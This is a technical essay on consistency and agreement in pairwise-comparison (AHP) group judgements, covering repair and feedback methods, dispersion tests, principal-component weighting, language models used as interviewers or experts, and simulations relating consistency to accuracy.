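Automatic repair is the quickest way to raise consistency, but it adds no information. Suppose the software moves each of expert A's answers halfway, on a logarithmic scale, towards the ratio of A's own derived weights. A's answers of 1, 2 and 8 become 1.26, 2.52 and 6.35, and CR falls from 0.19 to 0.05. The weights are still 5.0:3.2:1, because the changes cancel out within each row. A now passes the check, but the group result is the same as it would have been without the repair.

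Other repairs do change the weights, and not necessarily for the better. *Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method* (2022) describes an algorithm that alters a matrix until a chosen item overtakes another. In one example with four items, the target item starts last with a weight of 0.111, while the leader has 0.333. After three iterations, the target is first with 0.388. CI has fallen from 0.45 to 0.05, so judged by CI, the manipulated matrix looks far better than the original. *Specific Characteristics of Applying the Paired Comparison Method* (2009) objects to correcting errors without the expert because automatic correction does not always preserve significant data.

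The natural way to correct slips is to show experts their own contradictions. The analyst points to three answers that do not fit together and asks the expert to reconsider them. The expert does not learn what the others said, so the panel's errors stay as independent as before. But this only works for errors that produce contradictions. Expert C doubles the size of plot 1 in every comparison, so C's answers fit together and the analyst would have no reason to question them.

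Showing experts the group's view can expose errors like C's. This is the principle of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the panel's answers in between. *Modelling consensus building in Delphi practices for participated transport planning* (2015) combines it with AHP. In the first round, each panel member made 79 pairwise comparisons while a facilitator monitored their consistency. In the second, members saw their own weights beside the panel's first and third quartiles, which they were to use as reference points to "align" their judgements. One member had given the environmental criterion a weight of 0.56, when the quartiles were 0.14 and 0.54, and changed it to 0.50, just inside the range. We can't tell from the new weight whether this person reconsidered the importance of the environment or only wanted to be closer to the rest of the panel.

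### The 2017 feedback method

The method that Tsyganok and colleagues published in 2017, whose formula for rating comparisons appeared above, also relies on the group's view. It runs as follows:

1. The analyst checks that the answers are complete, meaning that at least one spanning tree links all the items. If not, the analyst asks for the missing comparison. Completeness can be a very weak condition. With four items and three experts, it is enough for one expert to compare items 1 and 2, another items 2 and 3, and another items 3 and 4.
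2. The software derives a set of weights from every spanning tree of every expert.
3. For each item, it collects all the estimated weights, rounds them to a fixed scale, and calculates an agreement index.
4. If the index exceeds 0.7 for every item, the analyst pools the weights and stops.
5. Otherwise the software builds a consistent matrix from the pooled weights. In the row of an item with too low an index, it finds the expert's answer that lies furthest from the pooled value.
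6. The analyst asks the author of that answer to move it towards the pooled value. The software then recalculates everything, and the process repeats until every index exceeds 0.7.

The agreement index uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. Suppose the scale has N grades and the estimates for one item occupy k of them. Let q_i be the share of the estimates at grade i. Let p_j be the gaps between neighbouring occupied grades, each divided by the total. (A final gap closes the circle from the highest occupied grade back to the lowest, so that the total depends only on N and k.) The two entropies are

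H(P) = −Σ p_j ln p_j and H(Q) = −Σ q_i ln q_i

H(Q) is high when the estimates are scattered over many grades, and H(P) is high when those grades are far apart. The software rescales both to run from 0 to 1, which gives H*(P) and H*(Q). The double-entropy index is

1 − (H*(P) + H*(Q))/2

The index equals 1 if all the estimates fall on the same grade. Because the estimates come from all the trees of all the experts, it drops when experts contradict themselves or disagree with one another.

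Here is one round with the three plots of land, whose true areas are in the ratio 4:2:1. Two experts answer correctly. The third also knows the right answers but reverses the last comparison and enters 1/4 instead of 4. This expert's spanning trees give the following weights:

| Comparisons used | Plot 1 | Plot 2 | Plot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a12 = 2 and a23 = 2 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| a12 = 2 and a13 = 1/4 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
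| a23 = 2 and a13 = 1/4 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The other two experts have six trees in total, all with the weights in the first row. If the software rounds to the nearest tenth, on a scale of nine grades from 0.1 to 0.9, seven estimates for plot 3 are 0.1, one is 0.3 and one is 0.7.

The gaps between these grades are 2 and 4 steps, and the closing gap is 6, so the shares are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Their entropy is 1.011. With three occupied grades, the entropy of the gaps can range from 0.566 to 1.099, so H*(P) is 0.84. The shares of the estimates are 7/9, 1/9 and 1/9, with an entropy of 0.684. The highest possible value is ln 9, or 2.197, so H*(Q) is 0.31. The index for plot 3 is 1 − (0.84 + 0.31)/2, or 0.43. It is 0.54 for plot 1 and 0.47 for plot 2, so all three plots are below 0.7.

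Pooling the trees with the 2017 ratings gives weights in the ratio 2.93:1.71:1, so plot 3 is 0.34 of plot 1 in the pooled matrix. The other two experts put it at 0.25. The third expert's answer is 4, by far the most distant in the row, so the analyst asks about it. If the expert spots the reversal and corrects the answer to 0.25, this one question removes the whole error, so all nine trees agree and every index is 1.

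The expert could instead take the pooled value as a hint and enter a ratio of 3. The indices would then be 0.88, 1 and 0.88, and the process would still stop. The index cannot show whether an expert has found a mistake or followed the group.

The method's threshold of 0.7 rests on empirical considerations, and Tsyganok and colleagues leave a derivation for later research. In their numerical example, with three experts and four items, every index is above the threshold from the start, so the example never reaches the feedback step. The method also finds the most distant answer by subtraction, which works poorly for ratios. If the pooled ratio is 3, an answer of 9 is 6 away and an answer of 1 is 2 away, although both differ from it by a factor of three. Experts who give high ratios will therefore get more requests than those who give low ones. Taking logarithms before subtracting would solve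 this.

An analyst who uses the index to guide revisions needs it to rise when an outlying estimate moves towards the others. Tsyganok and colleagues adopted double entropy partly because an older index did not do this reliably, but double entropy doesn't always do it either. For example, nine estimates on a nine-grade scale, with one at grade 1, one at grade 2 and seven at grade 7, give an index of 0.51. If the estimate at grade 1 moves up to grade 2, it comes closer to the majority, but the index falls to 0.46. This happens because the move leaves two occupied grades instead of three, and the rescaling of H(P) depends on that number.

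Roik (2024), in *Method for improving consistency of expert estimations in decisionmaking support*, examined several existing indices and found that none met all the requirements for feedback. The simpler replacement adds up the distances between all pairs of estimates, divides by the largest possible total, and subtracts the result from 1. In the example, this index correctly rises from 0.51 to 0.56. Roik sets the threshold at the value that only 5 per cent of arbitrary sets of estimates exceed. Tsyganok and Roik (2018), in *Method for evaluating and improving of the expert estimates consistency*, found that plain distances worked better than squared ones.

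### Asking each expert once, without a hint

Every extra round takes up the experts' time and puts pressure on them, because someone who hears from the analyst three times about the same answer will work out that the answer is unwelcome. Tsyganok (2013), in *Providing sufficient strict individual rankings' consistency level while group decision-making with feedback*, had already tried to limit how often experts were approached. That method, designed for small groups ranking a few items, used a genetic algorithm to choose the best expert to approach at each step.

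*Метод поліпшення узгодженості оцінок експертів у ході діалогу* ("A method for improving the consistency of experts' estimates in the course of dialogue"; Roik and Tsyganok, 2018) describes software that searches for the shortest path to sufficient agreement, so the analyst needs to approach each expert only once. The analyst does not tell the expert in which direction to change the answer.

Suppose five experts place an item at grades 2, 6, 6, 7 and 7 on a nine-grade scale, and the threshold is 0.7. The distances between all the pairs add up to 22, and the largest possible total is 48, so the pairwise-distance index is 1 − 22/48 = 0.54. If the expert at grade 2 moves to grade 4, the index rises to 0.71. None of the other four could raise it above 0.58 by moving alone. The shortest path to the threshold is therefore to ask only the expert at grade 2 to reconsider.

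Hiding from experts whether their answers are above or below the group's average helps the analyst tell a mistake from a real opinion. Suppose the expert at grade 2 had misread the question. This expert will probably answer 6 or 7 when asked neutrally to look at the comparison again. An expert who really believes in the low value will probably repeat it. If the analyst had said that the group's average was near 6, both experts might have moved up, and the analyst would have learned much less.

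Because the neutral question doesn't tell experts the desired direction, they may keep their answers or move them the other way. The software can calculate the shortest path only by assuming that experts will move as hoped. Roik and Tsyganok say only that their method significantly increases the probability of completing an appraisal successfully. The question is also not completely neutral, because an expert may guess that only outliers get a second request. An analyst could deal with this by also asking everyone to reconsider a few answers picked at random.

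### Checking answers as the expert enters them

Both methods begin only after the experts have finished. An alternative is to look for contradictions while the experts are still answering and remember the reasons for each answer.

Once the answers link all the items, directly or indirectly, each new answer closes a loop, and the software can test whether it is consistent with the earlier ones. With four items, the first such test comes at the fourth answer. Ágoston and Csató checked all 83,521 possible sets of four answers on Saaty's scale. Only about 16 per cent pass the 10 per cent rule if the four comparisons form a single loop, and about 15 per cent pass if three of them form a triangle. About five in six people answering at random would therefore get a warning with two questions left.

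Ishizaka and Siraj use software to compare each answer with the value that earlier answers imply. In their example, an expert says that item 1 is twice item 2 and six times item 3, which implies that item 2 is three times item 3, but the expert enters 5. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, 5 is compatible with implied values between 4 and 6, so the software flags the entry and suggests changing it to 3. If the expert insists on 5, the software shows how changing an earlier answer would affect the implied value. For example, changing the ratio of item 1 to item 3 from 6 to 8 raises the implied value to 4, which is within the tolerance.

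A tolerance of 20 per cent would produce many warnings. To find a more practical value, Ishizaka and Siraj generated 5,000 random matrices for each number of items and each level of tolerance, and found the tolerance at which three quarters of the matrices had a CR below 0.10. This tolerance ranged from 63.2 per cent for three items to 55.3 per cent for nine. They suggest a maximum of 50 per cent when the answer is 2, because a wider tolerance would allow the implied value to favour the other item.

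These tolerances are stricter for understatement than for overstatement. With three items, an entry triggers a warning if it is less than 0.61 times the implied value or more than 2.7 times it. An expert therefore gets a warning for understating a ratio by a factor of two, but not for overstating it by the same factor.

The method is meant to preserve ranks. In the five-item example, it would have exposed the fault that CR missed as soon as the expert entered the answer that put a at four times e, provided that the other two answers came first. But the simulations measured only CR and did not count how often rankings reversed, so it is unclear how well the method preserves ranks. Ishizaka and Siraj left tests with real users for later.

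Another risk is that experts will simply accept the software's suggestions. Suppose an expert compares item 1 with each of four others and then accepts the suggested values for the remaining six comparisons. The matrix is perfectly consistent, but it contains only four of the expert's own judgements. Under the model of independent errors, the logarithm of the ratio between two of those four items has a variance of 2σ², compared with 2σ²/5 if the expert had answered all ten questions independently. Accepting the suggestions therefore improves CR but makes the variance five times as high. Software that points out a contradiction without proposing a number avoids most of this loss.

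### Language models as interviewers and as experts

In *Improving AHP Consistency through Cognitive Collaboration with Large Language Models*, Maceika, Bugajev and Šostak (2025) propose using a chatbot to discuss inconsistencies with the expert. Most of the 24 recent articles they reviewed treat inconsistency as a numerical problem and solve it with an algorithm that doesn't explain its changes to the expert. They consider the usual cause to be a poor understanding of the task. Under their proposal, ordinary software calculates CR or a similar index. If the index is too high, a language model describes the contradiction in everyday words and asks for the expert's reasons. The expert then revises the answers, and the cycle repeats until the index is acceptable or the expert is satisfied.

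Maceika and colleagues start their illustration with an almost perfectly consistent matrix from an earlier study of construction projects, with psychological, economic, strategic and location criteria. They reversed one answer, changing the ratio of the psychological to the economic criterion from 1/3 to 3, which raised CR to 0.223. They then asked ChatGPT 5.2 to explain the problem in at most 100 words. It described two contradictory triangles, which is a useful hint because the reversed comparison is the only one that belongs to both. But it also advised the expert to soften the "extreme 5s", which were original answers unrelated to the error. An expert who followed that advice could have damaged two good judgements. This was a single example with no human participant, and they call for controlled experiments.

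In other recent work the language model is itself the expert, and software repairs its answers:

- *CritLens* (2026), a tool for making decisions from reviews, had a language model write 117 comparison matrices on subjects such as travel and health. Only 67 of them met the 0.10 limit. After an automatic search for nearby consistent values all of them did, and the mean CR fell from 0.105 to 0.007.
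- He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, use a limit of 0.15. Their software replaces the answers that deviate most from what the others imply. If the matrix still fails, the model has to make all the comparisons again.
- *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the model a limited number of rounds to revise its comparisons, and keeps a revision only if CR falls.
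- *Doc2AHP* (2026) calls blind numerical adjustment inadequate because it ignores what the judgements mean. A "leader" model issues recommendations, such as that safety should matter significantly more than cost, and the software turns them into constraints on the panel's weights.

None of these checks shows that the weights have improved. A model that answered 1 to every question would have a CR of 0 and pass immediately. The leader in *Doc2AHP* does add a reason from outside the matrix, but the result then depends on one model's judgement, which a panel is supposed to avoid.

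### When the outlier is right

The main objection to feedback is that moving outlying answers towards the average raises agreement and consistency even when those answers were right.

Suppose one of three experts has measured the plots of land and correctly answers 2, 2 and 4. The other two rely on a plan from before plot 1 was enlarged, when it had an eighth of its present area. Both answer 1/4, 2 and 1/2. Each expert's answers are perfectly consistent, so there is no contradiction to point out to any of them. But the double-entropy index for plot 1 is 0.43, so the 2017 method requires feedback.

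The method rates the two experts who agree with each other higher, and the pooled weights are in the ratio 0.88:2:1. In plot 1's row, the answer furthest from the pooled matrix is the 4 given by the expert who measured the land. The analyst therefore asks that expert to reconsider, even though the other two are the ones who are wrong.

If that expert concedes this comparison and enters 1, the answers become 2, 2 and 1, and the expert's CR rises from 0 to 0.19. Changing a single answer makes any fully consistent expert inconsistent, so one concession creates a reason to ask for another. If the expert eventually adopts the others' answers, everyone has a CR of 0 and every agreement index is 1. The unanimous panel's result, 1:4:2, understates plot 1 by a factor of eight relative to the other two plots, whereas an equally weighted average of the original answers would have given 1:2:1, which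 understates it by a factor of four.

Even when revision does no harm, it can improve the indices without making the pooled weights more accurate. Suppose every expert moves every answer halfway towards the pooled consistent matrix, on a logarithmic scale. The differences between the experts halve. Each expert's contradictions also halve, because the pooled matrix has none, and GCI falls to a quarter of its value. The pooled weights and their error stay the same, because moving everyone the same fraction of the way towards an average does not change the average.

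Tsyganok and colleagues acknowledge that the need to improve consistency is debated. They argue that improvement is necessary for the problems they deal with because these have a "ground truth", a set of real ratios between the items. If a true answer exists, two experts who contradict each other can't both be right, so it is reasonable to ask them to reconsider.

That justifies asking the question, but not revising towards the group. The true answer need not lie near the group's average, and it won't if the experts share a bias. Revising towards the group also gains little when the experts' errors are independent. If those errors are normally distributed and equally large, the plain average is already the best estimate, and moving the most distant answer closer to the group makes the estimate slightly worse on average. Revision towards the group helps when the outlying answers contain slips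 much larger than ordinary errors, such as the reversed comparison in the worked round, but a neutral question would usually uncover those too.

The other reply is that revision is voluntary. This is a good defence of Roik and Tsyganok's method, because the expert doesn't know which answer the analyst wants and can freely repeat the original one. It is a weaker defence of the 2017 version, in which the analyst asks for a change towards a known value. The only stopping rule in that version is that every index exceeds 0.7, and it has no provision for an expert who declines to revise.

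Neither reply helps much when the items are goals or values. If a panel's weights for safety and cost converge over several rounds, the members may have persuaded one another, or the minority may have given in because they were tired of being asked. There is no true ratio to compare the weights against, so the analyst would have to ask the members why they changed their answers.

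## Consistent experts who disagree with one another

Asking experts to reconsider can remove slips but often leaves real differences of opinion. Suppose expert D says safety is nine times as important as cost, and expert E says cost is nine times as important as safety. The geometric mean of 9 and 1/9 is 1, so the pooled weights are equal, although neither expert thinks the two goals are equally important.

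An expert who compares only two items can't be inconsistent, but the same thing happens with more items. If D weights three goals 9:3:1 and E weights them 1:3:9, both experts have a CR of 0. The pooled matrix is all ones, so its CR is also 0. The arithmetic mean of their weights is 5:3:5, which also matches neither expert's weights.

### Facts, values and different questions

If D and E are estimating a fact, such as the relative size of two plots of land, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of nine or more, because their ratios differ by a factor of 81. Ordinary noise is very unlikely to explain this gap. With a σ of 0.5, the difference between two experts' answers has a standard deviation of 0.71 on the logarithmic scale, and D and E are 4.39 apart. The analyst should look for a reversed answer, a misread question or a difference in the experts' data.

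The pooled ratio of 1 can still be a sensible hedge if the organisation has to act before it finds the cause. If D is right, the pooled ratio is wrong by a factor of 9, but E's ratio is wrong by a factor of 81. On a log scale, the squared error of the pooled ratio equals the experts' average squared error minus the variance of their answers, so pooling does better on average than picking one of the experts at random.

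If D and E are expressing values, neither has to be mistaken. The pooled ratio is then a compromise, justified only if the people concerned accept it, which they may have good reason to do. Suppose one plan scores 1 for safety and 0 for cost, a second scores 0 for safety and 1 for cost, and a third scores 0.6 on both. D prefers the first plan and E the second, but equal weights favour the third, which is the second choice of both.

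The pooled result also depends on who is on the panel. If someone who shares D's view joins, the pooled ratio rises from 1 to 2.1. The newcomer may bring new evidence if the question is factual, but only adds a vote if it is about values, so the organisation has to justify whom it invited.

Experts can also disagree because they are describing different things. *Group Decision Making with Dispersion in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Scala, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) examines how a nuclear power company ordered spare parts. The 25 experts worked at three power plants and the corporate offices, and five of them compared each set of influences on the process. When the researchers went back to the five who had compared influences related to preventive maintenance, most declined to change their answers because they thought the answers described their own site accurately, so all five may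 have been right despite disagreeing.

### Measuring how far experts disagree

*Dispersion of group judgments*, by Saaty and Luis Vargas, measures disagreement about a single comparison by its geometric dispersion. If m experts give answers a_1 to a_m with a geometric mean of g, the dispersion is

GD = exp[(1/m) × Σ |ln a_t − ln g|]

The dispersion is the factor by which a typical answer differs from the geometric mean. Answers of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a dispersion of 1.40, while answers of 1/4, 1/3, 1, 2 and 5 have a dispersion of 2.62. D and E's answers of 9 and 1/9 have a dispersion of 9.

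Saaty and Vargas accept the geometric mean only if fewer than 5 per cent of same-sized panels answering at random would have a smaller dispersion than the experts. The first set of five answers passes, with a probability of 0.005, and the second fails, with 0.315. If a comparison fails, they advise the group to discuss it further. To find out who disagrees most, the analyst sorts the answers and tests the lowest two, then the lowest three, and so on until the test fails.

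The test is very strict for small panels. Four experts who answer 1, 1, 3 and 3 fail it, because four random answers are this close about 9 per cent of the time, according to the published distribution. When Scala and colleagues simulated panels whose answers spanned four neighbouring grades of a nine-grade scale, 76 per cent of the panels with four experts failed, but only 3 per cent of those with 25 did. A small panel may therefore fail only because it has too few answers to establish agreement.

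Large panels can pass the dispersion test even when they are deeply divided. Suppose 25 people answer 3 and another 25 answer 1/3. The dispersion is 3, and the published distribution gives a probability of about 0.007, so the analyst may use the geometric mean of 1, which nobody chose. One reason is that the published distribution seems to overstate the dispersion of random answers. Its average for a panel of 50 is 3.75, but answers spread evenly over the logarithmic scale, as Saaty and Vargas assume, would have an average dispersion just under 3. The other reason is that dispersion depends only on distances from the geometric mean, so two opposing camps can have the same dispersion as one scattered group.

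Saaty's compatibility index measures disagreement about a whole set of weights. It compares two sets, v and w, by averaging (v_i/v_j) × (w_j/w_i) over all ordered pairs of items, including each item paired with itself. It equals 1 if the two sets are identical. The index is 11.4 between D's and E's weights for three goals, and 2.1 between either expert's weights and the pooled weights.

An analyst can also compare two experts' disagreement with what noise alone would produce, instead of with random answering. If errors are independent, noise gives the difference between the experts' log ratios a variance of 4σ²/n with n items, and the analyst can estimate σ from the contradictions in the whole panel's answers. With a σ of 0.5 and five items, noise will typically make two experts' ratios differ by a factor of 1.56. A factor of five is 3.6 standard deviations, so experts who differ by that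 much almost certainly disagree about substance.

### Weights from principal components

All six comparisons of the maintenance influences failed the dispersion test, and they failed again after a few experts had revised their answers. Scala and colleagues therefore looked for a way to pool answers that experts will not change. Their method still uses a weighted geometric mean, but takes the experts' weights from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the direction in which data vary most:

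1. The analyst takes the logarithm of every answer and makes a table with one row for each comparison and one column for each expert.
2. From this table, the analyst calculates the covariance matrix of the experts, which records how much each expert's answers vary and how far they move together with the others'.
3. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives one number per expert. The squares of these numbers sum to 1, and they become the experts' weights.

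For the maintenance panel, the weights were 0.295, 0.002, 0.551, 0.005 and 0.147. The third expert got more than half of the total weight, while the second and fourth together got less than 1 per cent. Scala and colleagues object to discarding minority judgements because the company needed a range of perspectives, but giving an expert a weight of 0.002 has almost the same effect as discarding their judgements.

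The method gives the most weight to experts whose answers vary most along the panel's main direction, but nothing in the calculation connects this variation with knowledge. Suppose one expert correctly answers that three plots are in the ratio 4:2:1, and another squares every ratio and gets 16:4:1. The second expert's logarithms are twice as large, so that expert gets 80 per cent of the weight. The pooled result is 12.1:3.5:1, which is further from the truth than the 8:2.8:1 that equal weights would give.

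The weights given to experts can also depend on the order in which the analyst lists the items. Suppose D's weights for the items are 9:3:1 again, and expert F's are 1:3:1. If the analyst lists the items in that order and uses the answers above the diagonal, F gets all the weight and the second item ranks first. If the analyst lists the second item before the other two, D gets 92 per cent of the weight and the pooled ratios, in the original order, become 7.5:3:1. The experts' opinions are the same in both cases, but the listing order determines which answers enter the table as reciprocals, and this changes the averages that the covariance calculation subtracts. Including every answer together with its reciprocal would remove the dependence on order, but D would then get all the weight for having the more extreme opinions.

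The method does not help with D and E either. Their logarithms are equal and opposite, so the eigenvector has entries of equal size and opposite sign. Squaring removes the signs, both experts get a weight of one half, and the pooled goals are equal again.

Scala, Rajgopal and colleagues (2014), in *Using Principal Components Analysis for Aggregating Judgments in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, give a smaller example with four experts and three items. They write that the weights ensure the judgements pass the dispersion test, but weighting doesn't bring the experts' answers closer together. The pooled answers also contradict one another. The first item is 4.6 times the second and the second is 0.47 times the third, which implies that the first is about 2.2 times the third, but the pooled answer for that pair is 0.25. The consistency ratio (CR) is about 0.47.

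A simulation in the 2015 paper shows that the method's results approach the ordinary geometric mean as the experts' answers converge. This is reassuring only for panels that agree, which don't need the method. Separate weights for each site, or a company-wide average based on how many parts each site orders, would have been easier for the spare-parts company to justify.

### When pooling overturns a unanimous first choice

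Experts can also agree on the best item and still get a different group result. Bozóki and Csató use an example with two experts to show that the eigenvector method depends on the order of pooling. The experts compare five items and judge most pairs equal. The first expert makes three exceptions: item 1 is twice item 3, item 2 is twice item 4, and item 3 is twice item 5. The second expert gives the same answers with items 3 and 5 exchanged. Both experts have a CR of about 0.05, which is within Saaty's limit.

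Item 1 has the highest eigenvector weight for each expert. Items 1 and 2 each have one advantage by a factor of two, but an advantage over a stronger item raises an item's weight more. For the first expert, item 1's advantage is over item 3, which has a weight of 20.3 out of 100, and item 2's is over item 4, which has a weight of 17.0.

Pooling preserves item 2's advantage but reduces item 1's. Both experts say that item 2 is twice item 4, so the pooled answer is still 2. One expert says that item 1 is twice item 3 and equal to item 5, while the other says the reverse. Both pooled answers are therefore the geometric mean of 2 and 1, which is 1.41. The eigenvector method adds up each item's answers after multiplying each one by the weight of the item compared. Item 1's two advantages of 1.41 exceed equality by 0.83 in total, while item 2's single advantage of 2 exceeds it by 1. Item 2 therefore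 overtakes item 1, although the pooled matrix is more consistent than either expert's, with a CR of about 0.02.

The row geometric mean can't overturn a unanimous choice in this way, because the order of pooling makes no difference to it. If w_i(t) is the weight that expert t gives item i, and there are m experts, then

ln w_i − ln w_k = (1/m) × Σ_t (ln w_i(t) − ln w_k(t))

If every expert gives item i more weight than item k, every term in the sum is positive, and so is the average. The same holds if the experts have unequal influence. It also holds for the eigenvector method when the experts are perfectly consistent, because the two methods then give identical weights.

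This guarantee does not prevent an item that nobody ranks first from winning. If two experts' weights are 8:7:1 and 1:7:8, the pooled weights are 2.8:7:2.8, which is a reasonable compromise. The guarantee also covers only one matrix at a time. When AHP combines several criteria, pooled judgements can reverse a unanimous preference, as in a case constructed by Forman and Peniwati. Van Den Honert and Lootsma, in *Group preference aggregation in the multiplicative AHP*, attribute such reversals to how the model represents the group's decision, and propose a geometric-mean procedure that avoids them.

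### Agreement as evidence of quality

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau dispute that a panel that agrees is more reliable than one that doesn't. According to *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009), they object that people may agree on poor answers. They prefer to judge each person's skill by whether that person gives different answers to different cases and similar answers when a case is repeated. Their CWS index divides the variation between a person's answers to different cases by the variation between their answers to the same case. Consistency in the AHP sense is different, because it concerns whether answers to different questions fit together.

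Weiss and colleagues tested the index on tasks with known right answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target. The researchers ranked the participants by accuracy and compared this ranking with two others:

| Task | Rank correlation of CWS with accuracy | Rank correlation of closeness to the group's average with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
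| Mental arithmetic | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Golf putting | 0.68 | 0.89 |

Closeness to the group did better both times, although the samples are too small to say by how much. This doesn't refute Weiss and Shanteau's argument, because the participants were all aiming at the same target and were reasonably good at the task, so their average was a fair substitute for the right answer. Weiss and colleagues recommend consensus only under that condition, which is hard to verify when nobody knows the answer.

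Evidence from professional experts is less favourable to consensus. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed 40 panels in which 698 experts estimated 586 quantities with known true values. The experts gave ranges as well as best guesses, so Cooke could check how often the true values fell where they expected. Agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. One measure of agreement was how often experts' 90 per cent ranges either all caught the true value or all missed it. Experts who agreed more with their colleagues tended to be more accurate in panels whose ranges were accurate overall, but less accurate in panels whose ranges were not.

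Cooke also found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts in where the true values fell within their stated distributions. If errors in pairwise comparisons were correlated as strongly, experts could agree closely because they made the same mistakes, and a panel of any size would be no more accurate than about 2.6 independent experts.

Disagreement is still useful because it can reveal errors that consistency checks miss, such as expert C's, as long as the other experts don't share them. When experts disagree widely about a fact, some of them must be wrong. Close agreement is good evidence that they are right only if they worked independently and from sound information.

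### When to report separate groups

A panel that remains divided has not necessarily failed. The statistician Jay Kadane, quoted in *A consensus–but it's a consensus of uncertainty* (2026), argues that consensus is "not necessarily a virtue at all", and *Consensus in Science* (2001) points to many cases of scientific progress without it. Averaging can hide a disagreement that is the panel's most important finding. Suppose six members weight three goals 9:3:1 and four weight them 1:3:9. The pooled weights are 1.55:1.25:1, which looks like a mild preference for the first goal, although every member thinks the first and third differ by a factor of nine.

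The panel should report separate groups if its members form distinct clusters that are further apart than their own noise can explain, and the gap remains after a neutral check for slips and misread questions. The clusters should appear across the whole set of weights, since a split on one comparison out of ten may be chance. An analyst can look for them by plotting the logarithms of the members' weights. The report should then give each group's pooled weights, size and reasons.

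When experts disagree about values, a single set of weights is appropriate only if they, or whoever appointed them, have agreed to accept a compromise. Weights from experts who describe different sites should be kept separate unless the organisation needs an average across the sites and can say how much each site should count. In a factual dispute, separate results are most useful when the groups rely on rival theories or data and nobody can yet show which is right. The organisation may still use the pooled estimate as a hedge, provided it also reports the split.

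The analyst should also work out which option ranks first under each group's weights. If the same option comes first every time, the organisation can go ahead without settling the dispute. If the top option differs, the decision-maker needs to know that the choice depends on which group is right or whose values should prevail.

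## What simulations show about consistency and accuracy

Consistency cannot settle a dispute between two groups that are both consistent. It would still help an analyst decide whom to trust if consistent experts were usually more accurate. In *On estimation of priority vectors derived from inconsistent pairwise comparison matrices*, Kazibudzki (2022) calls this link between consistency and accuracy the most critical assumption behind estimating weights, and describes it as "purely heuristic". The assumption is hard to test on real decisions because nobody knows the true weights, so researchers simulate experts whose errors they control.

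### The standard design

Many of these simulations use a design that goes back to Grzybowski (2015), in *New results on inconsistency indices*. Kazibudzki (2016), in *The quality of priority ratios estimation*, applies it to four items as follows:

1. The program draws true weights at random and builds the perfectly consistent matrix.
2. It picks one answer at random and multiplies it by a factor between 2 and 4, to represent a serious mistake.
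3. It multiplies every other answer by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, with an average of 1.
4. It rounds the answers to Saaty's scale and fills in the reciprocals.
5. It derives weights by the row geometric mean. It then calculates an inconsistency index and the mean absolute error, which is the average difference between the derived and the true weights.

Kazibudzki disturbed 500 sets of true weights 20 times each, which gave 10,000 matrices. The program sorted these into 15 groups, from the most to the least consistent, and compared the errors across the groups.

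Rounding judgements to a fixed scale can distort the weights even when the judgements are perfectly consistent. In Kazibudzki's example, the true weights are 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, and the expert knows the ratios exactly but has to use Saaty's scale. The ratio of 1.4 between the first two items becomes 1, and the ratios of 2.33 and 1.67 both become 2. The rounded answers are still consistent, but they give weights of 0.286, 0.286, 0.286 and 0.143, so the first item is now tied with the second and third.

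If the expert answers every question in both directions and rounds each answer separately, they still judge the first item equal to the second, but also judge the second to be only half of the first. These answers contradict each other, yet they give weights of 0.314, 0.264, 0.264 and 0.157, which have the right order and half the error.

### Group averages and single matrices

Kazibudzki compared six inconsistency measures by how well they put the 15 groups in order of error:

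| Measure | Rank correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Saaty's consistency index (CI) | 0.34 |
| Geometric consistency index (GCI) | 0.39 |
| An index from the "logarithmic utility" method of deriving weights | 0.57 |
| Average contradiction over all triples, on a logarithmic scale | 0.75 |
| Koczkodaj's K, which uses the worst triple | 0.93 |
| Grzybowski's index, which averages K's formula over all triples | 0.94 |

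Kazibudzki concludes that the usual measures of consistency can mislead decision-makers, and proposes a new one. The new measure is the average squared contradiction over all triples, on a logarithmic scale, divided by one plus the largest squared contradiction. Its rank correlation with error is between 0.996 and 1.

The comparison is weaker evidence against CI and GCI than it looks, because the "error" in the table is the 5 per cent quantile, the level that only the most accurate twentieth of each group stays below. An analyst cares more about typical and large errors, but Kazibudzki reports those only for the new measure. The low correlations show that the most accurate matrices in each group have similar errors at most levels of CI, so CI may still predict the average error.

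A rank correlation of 1 between group averages also leaves room for a lot of variation within each group. The results for the new measure include these mean absolute errors:

| Items | Group | 5% of errors are below | Median error | 5% of errors are above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Most consistent | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.072 |
| 4 | Least consistent | 0.022 | 0.064 | 0.145 |
| 9 | Most consistent | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
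| 9 | Least consistent | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.047 |

With four items, the median error is more than three times as high in the least consistent group as in the most consistent. But one in twenty of the most consistent matrices has an error above 0.072, which is larger than the typical error in the least consistent group. If the errors in each group are roughly lognormal, a matrix from the most consistent group is more accurate than one from the least consistent about nine times out of ten, while a matrix from the fifth group is more accurate than one from the twelfth only about two times out of three. With nine items, the errors in the most and least consistent groups barely overlap, so inconsistency predicts error much better.

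Kazibudzki's 2022 study repeats the test with another new index, which measures how far each item's weight is from the weight that the answers about it imply. The study covers 75,000 matrices with four to nine items, in 16 groups. The mean absolute error rises from 0.018 in the most consistent group to 0.068 in the least, and the rank correlation between inconsistency and error across the groups is 1.

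That result combines matrices of different sizes, which may exaggerate the correlation. Weights average 0.25 with four items but 0.11 with nine, so absolute errors are smaller in large matrices regardless of consistency. If small matrices also tend to have higher index values, some of the correlation is due to size rather than consistency.

Kazibudzki measured relative errors in 50,000 matrices with three to six items. The median error rises from 9 per cent in the most consistent group to 51 per cent in the least consistent. But a tenth of the matrices in the most consistent group have errors above 58 per cent, even though they are almost perfectly consistent.

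Kazibudzki suggests using such tables to judge individual results. In the 2016 simulation, when the new measure was about 0.32 for four items, 95 per cent of matrices had a mean absolute error below 0.121, and 95 per cent had an error above 0.020. An expert's weights of 0.345, 0.335 and 0.32 would then be too close to rank.

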